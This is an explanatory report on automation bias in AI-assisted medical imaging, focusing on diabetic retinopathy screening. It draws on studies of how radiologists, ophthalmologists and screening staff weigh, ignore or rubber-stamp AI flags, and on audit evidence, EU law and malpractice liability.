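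Estimating the weights requires the same radiologist's opinion of the same patient with and without AI. One group of 33 radiologists read every case in each condition, with at least two weeks between readings, and another group of 35 read 50 cases unaided and then again with the AI. The researchers took each radiologist's own odds from the unaided reading and used the reference diagnoses to work out how strong the AI's evidence is at each score. They then looked for the values of b and d that best reproduced the readings with AI.

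Radiologists also vary from one reading to the next, which could distort the weights. To reduce this, the researchers used other radiologists' readings of the same image, which aren't affected by the first radiologist's momentary lapses.

The best-fitting model gave a weight of b = 0.26 to the AI's evidence and d = 0.88 to the radiologist's own estimate. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's independent evidence is strong enough to multiply the odds by nine. The correct combined probability is 69%, but with the estimated weights the radiologist arrives at only 34%. If the radiologist recommends follow-up only above 50%, this patient will not be recommended for it, even though the AI's warning was strong and correct.

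### Counting the same shadow twice

Giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself explain why the radiologists failed to improve. A radiologist who makes only this mistake adjusts their assessment in the right direction but not far enough, so the AI should still help a little.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose a faint shadow leads the AI to report a 30% chance of an abnormality that few patients have. On its own, that score is a mild warning. But if the radiologist has already seen the shadow and judged it harmless, the score may add nothing. It may even be reassuring, if a worrying shadow would have scored higher. A radiologist who raised their estimate anyway would be counting the shadow twice.

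When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities on average with access to it than without it, whereas an ideal reader would have given lower ones. A model that included double counting fitted the readings much better than two models that accounted for the overlap.

This explains how an accurate AI can leave average performance unchanged. Its predictions improved radiologists' readings when they gave a low probability of an abnormality, but made them worse when the probability was intermediate. Radiologists who were unsure also benefited from the predictions, while those who were confident that nothing was there did worse with them. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its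 prediction.

That conclusion may not hold for DR. The AI was an academic model from 2019 that displayed probabilities, whereas many DR products give only a label. However, confusion about percentages probably doesn't fully explain why radiologists neglected the AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports the same neglect when the AI gives a recommendation in words, and suggests that people who are more confident in their initial judgment give the AI less weight.

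### Some radiologists improve and others get worse

Radiologists also varied widely around the average. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, 48% of radiologists improved with AI on the two main kinds of abnormality. *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analyzed an earlier version of the data, covering 140 radiologists and 15 diagnostic tasks, and found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. One of the researchers, quoted in Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?*, said that AI helped some radiologists and hurt others.

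This is compatible with Dratsch's finding that experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions, because Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of an AI that was often right. A senior radiologist who resists wrong advice may also resist good advice, and so gain nothing overall. According to Agarwal and colleagues, how accurately radiologists judge their own ability predicts benefit better than experience does.

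These differences persist in ordinary practice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied the introduction of an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Their data covered 117,063 CT scans and 389 radiologists in one American hospital system. The AI moved flagged scans to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert.

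Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. Some rejected half of the positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them. How often radiologists agreed with the AI was again not clearly related to their experience.

Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think the radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or may have stopped checking them so carefully. The study's records cannot be used to tell which explanation is correct, because they show whether the radiologist and the AI agreed, not which of them was right.

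The hospital's software also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over an alert. Radiologists who did this for about 8% of alerts agreed with 81% of the AI's positive results, as did those who did it for about 45%. Those who did it for 26% agreed with 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least engaged radiologists bypassed the alerts, while the most engaged examined them and sometimes rejected them. If so, two graders in a DR service could overrule the same share of flags even though one ignored them and the other checked them carefully.

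### Looking again or giving way

Asking readers why they changed an answer can help show whether they reconsidered the image or deferred to the AI. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) did this with ten radiology residents in Romania in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*. Each resident rated 223 breasts without AI, then reviewed the images four weeks later while seeing the AI result and their own first rating. Residents who changed the BI-RADS category or their confidence had to choose one of three reasons.

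| Stated reason | Category changed (216 readings) | Only confidence changed (325 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI highlighted an overlooked finding | 79 (37%) | 18 (6%) |
| Trust in the AI over their first judgement | 70 (32%) | 271 (83%) |
| Other or unclear | 67 (31%) | 36 (11%) |

When residents changed the category, they cited an overlooked finding as the reason about as often as trust in the AI, but when they changed only their confidence, they nearly always cited trust. Most changes in confidence were increases, yet exact agreement with the expert ratings rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

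When the AI found nothing, residents changed the category in 79 readings, 67 of them to a less suspicious one. The AI had marked no spot in these readings, so it is unlikely to have highlighted a finding they had overlooked. If residents gave an overlooked finding as their reason only where the AI had marked something, that reason accounts for 79 of those 137 changes, or 58%. The changes made after a "no findings" result would then all be due to deference or remain unexplained.

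Deference is sometimes right. Of the 216 changed categories, 131 moved closer to the experts' rating and 80 moved further away. Residents also agreed more often on which breasts were suspicious enough to consider a biopsy, identifying 82.3% of them, up from 72.0%. These figures don't show whether changes based on a second look were right more often than changes based on trust.

The stated reasons may also be unreliable. A resident who deferred to the AI might prefer to say that it had pointed out something new. Some of the changes might also have happened on a second review without AI, but nobody did such a review. Cîrlig and colleagues did not deliberately include wrong AI results, so their study reports what residents said about deference but does not measure how often it led them into error.

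### How one reader can make both mistakes

The weights from the chest X-ray study can produce both mistakes, even if a reader never switches between trusting and distrusting the AI. The radiologist in the earlier example started at 20% and reached only 34% after seeing a correct warning, which is under-reliance if follow-up begins at 50%.

Now suppose the same radiologist puts another patient's chance of disease at 55%, and the patient does have the disease. The AI wrongly reports no disease, and its finding should divide the odds of disease by nine. Using the same weights as before, the radiologist lowers the estimate to 40% and changes a correct answer to a wrong one. This counts as over-reliance, even though the radiologist gave the AI far too little weight. An ideal reader would have lowered the estimate to 12% and made the same error, because nothing available at the time showed that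 the AI was wrong.

Weak evidence from the AI can therefore change a judgement near the threshold, while even strong evidence may not change a confident reader's mind. The Romanian residents showed much the same pattern. They changed the category in 27% of readings when they had first rated their confidence at two out of five, but in only 3.6% when they had rated it at five. The same DR grader could likewise abandon a correct referral on a borderline eye and dismiss a correct AI flag on an eye that looked clear.

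Readers may also doubt a flag more readily than the absence of one. Taib's readers missed more cancers that the AI left unmarked, but dismissed more of its false marks. The hospital radiologists rejected 16% of positive results and only 3% of negative ones, though clots are uncommon, so most negative results were probably right. A DR grader who sees every AI result could wrongly accept a negative result or wrongly reject a positive one. A grader who over-reads only flagged images never sees a "no disease" label, so the habit of doubting flags matters more for that grader.

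## What happens when a flagged report is signed without a second look?

When a clinician signs a flagged report without looking at the photographs, the record shows a human check that never happened. The clinician may confirm the flag, which leaves any mistake by the AI uncorrected, or sign a report of normal findings without addressing the flag, so a correct warning is ignored.

### One patient, two signatures

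Karen is an invented patient, aged 58, who has had diabetes for 15 years. A nurse takes four photographs of her eyes, and the software flags the left eye as having referable DR because of exudates near the centre of the macula. The flag is correct. The same eye also has new vessels on the optic disc, which make her case urgent, but the software's only labels are "referable" and "not referable".

The table shows what her record might contain if the clinician never opened the photographs.

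| Entry | Unread agreement | Unanswered flag |
|---|---|---|
| AI result | Referable DR, left eye | Referable DR, left eye |
| Signed grade | Referable DR, left eye | No DR, either eye |
| Comment on the flag | None | None |
| Photographs opened, if the software logs this | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Next step | Routine referral | New photographs in a year |

If the grader signs off on the AI result without checking the scan, Karen goes to the right clinic but joins the wrong queue. Nothing in her record looks odd, because the AI result and the signed grade match. If the grader signs a normal report without addressing the flag, she goes home with untreated proliferative disease. In that case the flag contradicts the report, so the service could find the error by listing every flagged patient with a normal report.

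That list would also include careful readings. A grader who examined the photographs, mistook the exudates for drusen and wrote no comment would leave the same entries, except for the number of photographs opened.

If the flag had been false, agreeing with it unchecked would have sent Karen to a specialist unnecessarily, while signing without responding to it would have given her the right result by luck. The earlier measures of reliance don't neatly cover either case. Agreeing with a false flag unchecked counts as over-reliance only if the clinician would have rejected it after looking.

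### How ophthalmologists in Aalborg used the AI

A Danish study shows how doctors can come to pay less attention to DR photographs in daily work. For *If I Had All the Time in the World*, Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven ophthalmologists at Aalborg University Hospital, which introduced AI into its DR screening in 2018, and watched three of them work for about four hours each.

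Bach, Brok and Nørgaard explain in *Mitigating Bias in AI-supported Decision-making* (2022), the master's thesis behind the paper, that each day one ophthalmologist reads images from across the region without meeting the patients. The doctor receives an OCT scan and ten fundus photographs for each patient and must finish within an hour of receiving them.

The software displays the ten original photographs, then the same ten with the AI's marks. A black line traces each suspected lesion, and a green, yellow or red edge indicates how many lesions the AI found. The AI looks only for microaneurysms and haemorrhages, not for exudates, new vessels, swelling at the macula or eye diseases other than DR. A green edge therefore means only that the AI found no microaneurysms or haemorrhages, and the eye may still be diseased.

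One ophthalmologist cautioned against relying entirely on the AI because it had given a green label to a photograph showing a large tumour. The paper does not report whether the label delayed the tumour's discovery, so her account does not show that the error caused harm. The doctors also complained that the AI missed some microaneurysms and haemorrhages and often marked harmless pigment as a lesion.

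Despite these complaints, the colours changed how the ophthalmologists worked. When all of a patient's photographs were green, they spent roughly 5 seconds on each instead of 15.

Three of the seven doctors considered the AI too basic to be of much use, but two of those three said they went faster when everything was green. One of the two was unsure what determined the colours. The doctors paid more attention to yellow and red edges, and when a single photograph was yellow, two of the doctors would check whether the AI had labelled it correctly.

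These doctors did look before signing, if only for five seconds. But one said that if she trusted the AI and had its answer from the start, she could "shortcut looking through all the images". The ophthalmologists also worried that the same software might falsely reassure optometrists who use it outside the hospital, but they did not express that worry about themselves.

Bach and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their study cannot show whether the faster readings missed any disease. A clear eye may also take less time to read regardless of the colour surrounding it, and nobody timed these doctors on similar photographs without the AI's marks.

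### Three prompts against anchoring

Bach and colleagues see the colours as a source of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. They built a prototype with three prompts to counter anchoring and showed it to six ophthalmologists, five of whom had taken part in the first study.

| Prompt | How it works | Reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Hear the story first | The AI result stays hidden until the doctor enters a diagnosis | Two doctors objected to losing the quick overview; four did not mind |
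| Decision justification | A doctor who finds an abnormality must write down the reasons before seeing the AI result | Doctors saw it as extra work that repeated the patient record |
| Consider the opposite | If the doctor finds nothing but the AI does, the AI's finding appears | Four thought it the most helpful for avoiding misses, but some felt it was correcting them |

Hiding the AI result would prevent a doctor from copying it, but the doctor could still enter "normal" without looking. "Consider the opposite" would show the doctor an unanswered flag again, but the prototype asked for written reasons only when the doctor had found something, so a doctor could still dismiss a flag without explaining why.

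Three of the six doctors doubted that the prompts would make them more accurate, because they thought their diagnoses had little room to improve. The other three expected an improvement but thought the prompts would take extra time. One doctor who distrusted the AI compared its corrections to a janitor lecturing an executive. According to the thesis, none of the six thought the prompts were realistic given their workload. These are opinions about a prototype, and the study did not test whether the prompts prevent errors.

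### What a real reading looks like

An auditor needs to know how experts normally look at fundus photographs before they can recognise a report that was signed without a second look. Murphy, Armitage and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Visual Search Behaviour of Experts When Screening for the Presence*, tracked the eyes of 15 optometrists and eight ophthalmologists with specialist training in the retina. Each graded 20 photographs on the five-step international scale, without AI or a time limit.

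The readers looked mostly around the macula, the optic disc and the two arcades (the large vessels that arch above and below the macula). The most common route in correct readings started at the macula, followed the upper arcade and then the lower one, and ended at the optic disc. The most common route in incorrect readings started on the side nearest the nose and moved across the image. Murphy and colleagues conclude that a structured search is associated with higher accuracy. They inferred these routes from groups of similar eye movements, so a reader who takes a different route may still be reading properly.

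The experts spent about a third of their time looking at the whole photograph and most of the rest zoomed in. Overall, zooming did not differ between correct and incorrect readings.

When Murphy's experts read an image correctly, the ophthalmologists spent an average of about 10 seconds on the macula alone, and the optometrists about 12. The doctors in Aalborg spent about half that on an entire green photograph. But the comparison is unfair to the Aalborg doctors, because Murphy's experts had to choose an exact grade and knew the researchers were recording their eye movements, and four fifths of their images showed DR.

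When readers graded a photograph correctly, their eyes travelled a shorter distance across it, and each visit to an area was usually briefer. Experts paused on the macula about 32 times when they graded proliferative disease correctly, compared with 43 when they got it wrong. An expert who recognises a disease at once doesn't need to keep going back to the same areas, as an unsure one does.

Moderate DR was an exception. Each visit to the macula lasted 1.10 seconds on average in correct readings and 0.88 seconds in incorrect ones. The difference is small and, with so many comparisons, could be due to chance. But referral usually begins at moderate disease, so a rushed reading there could be especially harmful.

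Viewing time alone is weak evidence of how carefully a clinician checked. A five-second viewing may come from an expert who has seen enough or from someone who barely looked, and a long one may mean only that the clinician left the window open while answering the phone.

### What could reveal an unread signature

Other records can help, but each has innocent explanations too.

| Evidence | What would look suspicious | What else could explain it |
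|---|---|---|
| Image-opening log | A signature before any photograph was open | The reader used thumbnails or another viewer |
| Viewing time | Readings far shorter than the same person's usual ones | Clear eyes, or an easy diagnosis |
| Zoom log | No zooming during a whole session | A large screen |
| Gaze recording | No look at the macula or the main vessels | A badly adjusted eye tracker |
| Human and AI grades | Agreement on nearly every case | An AI that is nearly always right |

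The image-opening log is the strongest single piece of evidence, provided it covers every way of viewing the photographs, because a clinician cannot have examined an image that never appeared on a screen. Gaze recordings would show more, but they require special equipment, and routine use would mean watching staff very closely.

A run of grades that match the AI's is stronger evidence of automation bias when the AI is often wrong. If 95% of flags are correct, even a perfect grader would confirm ten in a row about 60% of the time, so such a run is little evidence of bias. In the North East London evaluation, only 47% of the flags from MONA's system were for referable DR. At that rate, a perfect grader would confirm ten in a row only about once in 1,900 runs.

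Real graders make mistakes, so ten confirmations in a row are less remarkable. A grader who confirms 90% of true flags and 30% of false ones would confirm all ten in about one run out of 220. That is rare for one grader on one morning, but it will happen occasionally in a service that checks thousands of flags.

It would be fairer to compare each grader's record with their own earlier work. If someone's viewing time halved after the service started using the AI and their agreement with false flags rose, that would be much better evidence than either change alone. To find out which flags were false, the service would need another person to regrade a sample of the images.

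Even a complete log shows only that someone looked at the photographs, not whether they formed their own opinion. A clinician can open all four, look at the areas the software marked and agree with it. In Taib's breast screening study, readers searched the images almost as much with AI as without it, but they missed more cancers when they used it.

### Is an unread agreement wrong if the AI is right?

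Accepting an accurate AI result without checking it can be better for patients than checking it badly. In the earlier worked example, signing every flagged report without a second look would have sent nine more patients with referable DR to a specialist, but it would also have led to 63 more needless referrals. That could be worthwhile where specialists have room for the extra patients. Signing without a second look would also give the grader more time for photographs the software could not assess.

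The argument is much weaker for an AI that raises many false flags. If readers confirmed every flag from NEC's system in North East London without checking the scans, they would refer nearly three quarters of the patients, which would defeat much of the purpose of screening.

Accuracy for DR is also no measure of accuracy for other diseases. The ophthalmologist in Aalborg knew that a green label did not rule out a tumour. A patient told that a doctor has read the photographs may reasonably assume the doctor would have noticed a tumour.

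The main objection is that the signer vouches for a check that did not happen. In their ethics review *Automation complacency*, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) call this "decision substitution" passed off as decision support, and argue that it makes it impossible to say who is responsible for the decision. They also point out that time pressure can turn a support tool into a substitute, even if the vendor sells it only as support.

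Signing a report without checking it also corrupts the data a service uses to monitor its AI. If graders copy the AI's result, the service will see high agreement and may take it as proof that the AI is accurate. A later evaluation that used those grades as its reference standard would partly compare the AI with itself. The economist Johannes Walter says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," and managers who believe a person is checking may also relax other safeguards.

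An AI's accuracy is therefore a reason to issue its result openly without human review, as autonomous services do. A report that said "AI result accepted, photographs not reviewed" would give the patient the same care as one signed in agreement by someone who hadn't looked at the photographs, and it wouldn't mislead anyone.

### What the law asks of the person who signs

The EU's AI Act, the main European law on artificial intelligence, mentions automation bias by name. Its rule on human oversight, which appears in current form in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers "high-risk" systems. Their providers must make it possible for the people overseeing them to:

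- understand what the system can and cannot do
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- disregard or override it, or stop the system.

Most AI medical devices count as high-risk because an outside body must assess them before sale, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The duties now apply to these devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. The delay comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms is in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendments, also lets the European Commission limit some AI Act duties where device law already gives equal protection. The rules that eventually apply to DR software may therefore differ somewhat from Article 14.

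Article 14 would not clearly forbid either kind of signature given without a second look. It requires providers to help clinicians stay aware of automation bias, but does not require clinicians to open the photographs. It requires separate verification by two people only for certain biometric identification systems. It also mentions only over-reliance on AI, although ignoring a flag can do as much harm.

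Awareness may not be enough anyway. The doctors in Aalborg knew that their AI missed things, and they still sped up when it showed green. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. The one-hour deadline in Aalborg came from how the hospital organised its screening, so a warning from the software company would not have changed it.

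In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from medical device regulation, but not software that analyses medical images. DR software that reads photographs is therefore not exempt, even if a clinician confirms every result.

When something goes wrong, the law has traditionally held the clinician responsible. The review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* argues that as AI becomes more autonomous, the law will have to divide liability among clinicians, developers, manufacturers and healthcare organisations. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

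When an autonomous DR system reads a scan, there is no human reader to accuse of negligence. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, written from Romanian practice, distinguishes liability for a person's fault from liability for defective equipment. On that distinction, a claim over a missed case would probably be against the manufacturer. The clinic could still be at fault if it used the system on unsuitable patients or failed to act on a positive result.

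A clinician who signs a flagged report without reviewing it is in a worse position, because the patient receives what is in practice an autonomous result under the clinician's name, possibly from software that no regulator has cleared for autonomous use.

### What mock jurors punish

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that missing a finding is legally riskier when AI has correctly flagged it than when there was no flag. In the best-known experiment, a 2025 study in NEJM AI by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, more than 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, then judged whether the radiologist was liable. Bernstein, quoted in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), said that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

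The percentages below come from a summary by AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology.

| Missed finding | Held liable when the AI also missed it | Held liable when the AI flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same error in each row, so the difference in verdicts came from the AI's output. One likely reason is that a lesion looks obvious once someone has pointed it out. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who made this point about jurors long before modern AI. Some hospitals now store the AI's findings permanently with the images, so a jury could later see a mark on the spot the doctor missed.

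When jurors learned that half of the AI's flags were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. More than half of the flags from every system in the North East London evaluation were false, so a DR grader who dismissed a flag might have a reasonable defence if the service had measured that share and the court heard about it.

A follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, asked 282 people to judge another missed brain bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist reviewed it twice, though the mistake was the same. Penn State, where some of the researchers work, notes that the study did not explore why. Participants may have taken the second review as a sign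 of care, and so value a real second look. But the result could also encourage a clinician to open the images again just so the log shows it.

Doctors judge their colleagues in much the same way. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked lay people in the US and Germany, along with German physicians, to consider a doctor whose patient had come to harm. They rated how reasonable the doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose was on a seven-point scale. The physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. The table shows the results when the AI had recommended the standard dose.

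| Raters | Doctor accepted the AI's advice | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US lay people | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German lay people | 5.24 | 4.73 |

When the AI recommended an unusual dose, accepting or rejecting it made no meaningful difference. The American results match those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). They fit the radiology experiments, in which disagreeing with a correct AI also counted against the doctor. However, they concern drug doses rather than eye scans, and come from people who answered an online survey without sitting through a trial.

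Confirming every flag may then be the legally safest course for a DR grader. A needless referral means an extra appointment and some worry for the patient, while a dismissed flag can end in blindness and a lawsuit. If enough graders reasoned this way, the over-read would no longer remove false flags, which is its main purpose. Graders would also have little reason to look at the photographs before agreeing. The dosing experiments varied whether the doctor accepted the AI's advice, not whether the doctor checked it first, so they cannot show how a court would treat a grader who confirmed a wrong flag without looking at the photographs.

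## Why do correct flags go unused in screening services?

Some correct flags go unused because clinicians reject them or fail to act on them, but in the few services that report figures, more go unused because the patient never reaches a specialist. Many studies of AI screening count only how many patients attend, so they provide little evidence of what clinicians did with the flags.

### From the camera to treatment

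The AI correctly flagged the scan of Karen, the invented patient with exudates near the centre of her macula, but the flag could still fail to help her in four ways.

| Point on the path | What goes wrong | Is it under-use by clinicians? |
|---|---|---|
| Over-read | A grader takes the exudates for drusen and downgrades the eye | Yes |
| Response | A nurse or doctor sees the result and does nothing, or never opens it | Yes |
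| Referral | Everyone accepts the flag, but nobody sends the referral | Yes, unless a specialist already treats her |
| Attendance | Karen gets an appointment and does not go | No |

A forgotten referral is not strictly under-reliance, because the clinician may have agreed with the flag. Whether patients attend depends mainly on them, though how staff deliver the result can affect it. Clinics that never adopt AI are a separate case because they receive no flags.

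### The over-read at Stanford

In *AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Dow, Khan and colleagues tested over-reading at seven primary care and endocrinology clinics in Stanford's San Francisco Bay Area screening programme. The clinics used IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore. Medical assistants photographed patients without widening their pupils, and the software looked for more-than-mild DR. The reference standard was an in-person examination by a retina specialist.

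| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of positive results that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95.5% | 60.3% | 47.7% |
| Retina specialists reading the photographs | 69.5% | 96.9% | about 84% |
| AI, then a specialist's over-read of positives | 95.5% | 98.2% | 95.5% |

These percentages imply that 22 of the 80 patients with both an AI result and an examination had referable disease. The AI flagged 21 of them, along with 23 patients who did not have it. Dow and colleagues then simulated an over-read, in which the most experienced specialist checked all 44 flags. The specialist confirmed all 21 true flags and only one false one, which would have halved referrals without dropping any correctly flagged patient.

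Other results in the same paper suggest that this is too optimistic. Dow and colleagues also had two specialists read the photographs, with a third settling disagreements. Their consensus was that five patients had no referable disease, although both the AI and the examination had found it. If the specialists had done the over-read this way, they would have rejected five of the 21 correct flags (24%), and sensitivity would have fallen to about 73%.

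The paper reports that the consensus differed from the single specialist in only two of the 80 patients. If so, the single specialist must also have missed at least three of the five, which contradicts the simulated result. The published figures are inconsistent, though they may come from different sets of readings. The over-read clearly removed most false referrals, but it is much less certain that it did so without causing any disease to be missed.

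Four of the five patients had microaneurysms or small haemorrhages, so their disease was probably close to the border between mild and moderate. The fifth had exudates, which an OCT scan confirmed. That patient's case is the clearest example of a correct flag that specialists would have overruled.

A high share of correct overrides can hide the loss of correct flags. The consensus rarely called a healthy eye diseased, so it would probably have rejected about 20 of the 23 false flags. Adding the five correct flags it would have rejected gives roughly 25 overrides, of which four in five would have been right. A manager who saw only that figure might be satisfied, even though the readers would have rejected a quarter of the correct flags.

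Some of the overrides counted as right are also debatable. In two patients whom both the specialists and the examiner had cleared, a closer look at the images showed a definite haemorrhage. Experts often disagreed about the cases the AI seemed to get wrong. Agreement between human readings of the same patient was 0.06 when the AI disagreed with the examination and 0.71 when the two agreed, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

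Most of the examined patients had come because the AI had flagged them or could not grade their photographs, so they were not a random sample. In ordinary screening, where disease is rarer, a smaller share of flags would be correct. One of the researchers owned stock in the company that makes IDx-DR.

### Over-reading in Thailand's national programme

In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) tested an AI inside Thailand's national screening programme, with retina specialists over-reading the images. The specialists missed more disease than the AI did, with a sensitivity of 84.8% compared with 91.4%, while specificity was similar.

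If these two figures cover the same patients, they give a range for the number of correct flags the over-readers rejected. Out of 100 patients with the disease, the AI flagged about 91 and the over-readers about 85, so the over-readers must have missed at least 6.6 patients whom the AI had caught. They missed 15.2 in total, so the number cannot be higher than that. If the over-reader had the last word, between 7% and 17% of the AI's correct flags would have gone unused.

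The Stanford over-read could help a lot because the AI there raised so many false flags. The Thai specialists had much less to correct. When software is already about as specific as the people checking it, each flag they override is more likely to belong to a patient who needs treatment.

Neither result shows why the readers disagreed with the AI. A specialist may have seen the flag and dismissed it, or may have missed the lesion, as specialists also do without AI.

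### False flags and unreadable photographs

Readers have good reason to doubt a flag when many earlier ones were wrong. At Stanford, fewer than half of the flags were right. The Australian study *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Scheetz, Koca and colleagues, 2021) found that 31 of 52 flags were right among patients whose photographs human graders could assess.

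Flags for swelling at the macula can be less reliable than other flags because a flat photograph does not show the swelling. HealthDay's *AI-OCT-Based System Noninferior for Diabetic Macular Edema Detection* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 276 patients whose photographs suggested swelling. When the service referred every patient based on the photographs alone, 69.1% were false positives. When a second AI read an OCT scan before referral, the figure was 24.1%, and none of the patients it held back had the swelling.

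A clinician who sees two wrong macular flags for every right one could easily start to dismiss the flags, but none of these studies followed readers over time to see whether wrong flags made them reject more right ones. Radiologists gave too little weight even to a fairly accurate AI, so wrong flags are unlikely to be the only reason right ones go unused.

The distance patients must travel after a referral may also matter. According to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, most Thai patients with diabetes live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually work. A nurse who has seen patients make that trip unnecessarily may hesitate to send the next one.

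Photographs that the AI cannot grade add to the problem, because services usually refer those patients as well. At Stanford, the AI rejected 36.5% of patient visits as ungradable. A single specialist could read the photographs from 88.1% of those visits, so most of these referrals were due to the software's limits rather than unusable photographs. Dow and colleagues warn that a high rejection rate can overwhelm referral clinics and make doctors rely less on the system.

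Ignoring ungradable results would be a mistake. Among 35 eyes that neither the AI nor the specialist could grade from the photographs, an examination found referable disease in three. "Refer" is used both for patients whose photographs can't be graded and for those with visible disease, so a doctor who has learned to discount the first group may also discount the second.

### Results that do not fit the clinic's work

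An accurate result can go unused because it arrives late, needs extra steps or reaches someone who does not know what to do with it. Early evidence came from Thailand, where Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics using an AI from Google (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). Before the AI was introduced, a nurse assessed each photograph and then sent it to an ophthalmologist. The researchers found that nurses varied in how well they judged the images, so a quick second opinion should have been useful.

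Conditions in the clinics were an obstacle. Beede and colleagues concluded that these conditions affected the model's performance, the nurses' work and the patients' experience. Cleland, Makupa and colleagues (2024) reported in *Implementing an artificial intelligence system into a diabetic eye screening programme* that the software's need for an internet connection limited its performance.

Cleland and colleagues used that experience when they chose an AI for northern Tanzania, where rural hospitals have limited internet access. They picked SELENA+, which runs offline on a laptop and returns "Referable" or "Non-referable" within seconds. The programme's photographer learned to use it in less than an hour and gives patients the result without sending it to a doctor first.

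Poor photographs have been harder to fix than poor connections. In a later Thai study that used ARDA, Google's system, 58.3% of images were ungradable (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026, *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*). The clinics did not widen patients' pupils at first, but started using drops to do so in the fourth month.

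The Australian clinics also had an offline system, but staff had to transfer each image from the camera to the AI. Scheetz and colleagues interviewed eight health professionals there. The screening staff's most frequently mentioned condition for routine use was an efficient set-up, ideally one that took and graded the picture in a single step. They also lacked confidence in explaining abnormal results to patients. The interviews did not measure how many flags staff failed to act on.

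### One disease, and doubts about local accuracy

An AI that looks for only one disease may not save the doctor any reading. Cleland and colleagues point out that SELENA+, as used in Tanzania, does not refer patients for other blinding conditions such as glaucoma, which a human grader would usually notice. These conditions are common among the people it screens, most of whom are over 50. A doctor who has to look at every photograph anyway may rely on their own reading instead of the flag.

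A useful flag can also look wrong when the reader is asked only whether the patient has DR. One Stanford patient with a positive AI result had a blocked retinal vein but no DR. The specialists who read the photographs suspected the blockage and still marked the patient positive. An over-reader whose job was only to confirm DR could have cancelled a referral that the patient needed.

Clinicians may also doubt that an AI tested elsewhere will work on their patients, and sometimes they are right. In the Australian study, specificity was 91.5% in two hospital diabetes clinics but only 70.0% in Aboriginal medical services. The developers had trained the software only on images from Chinese adults. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that differences in retinal pigment may have contributed, along with poorer photographs of older patients with more eye disease. One of the cameras also gave much worse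 results than the others, so the cause is unclear.

Staff in those clinics said they would trust the AI more if they saw evidence that it was valid, and some wanted a clinician to confirm its results. In Tanzania, Cleland and colleagues could not find a licensed DR system trained on African data, so they looked for one with published results from an African population. SELENA+ had been accurate in neighbouring Zambia.

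The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* describes a 2026 comparison of four commercial systems on Tanzanian patients, which found meaningful differences in accuracy. Trusting AI in general would therefore be no better than distrusting it. A clinician's doubts may be justified for one product, but with another they may lead to patients losing their sight.

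### Flags that never become referrals

Clinicians can refer fewer patients than the AI flags without ignoring any flags. In the Australian study, the AI flagged 74 of 236 patients for DR, but staff referred only ten for newly discovered DR. The rules called for a referral only if the disease was previously undiagnosed, and many patients had recently had an eye examination. Some of the 74 flags were false, and some came from photographs that human graders could not assess.

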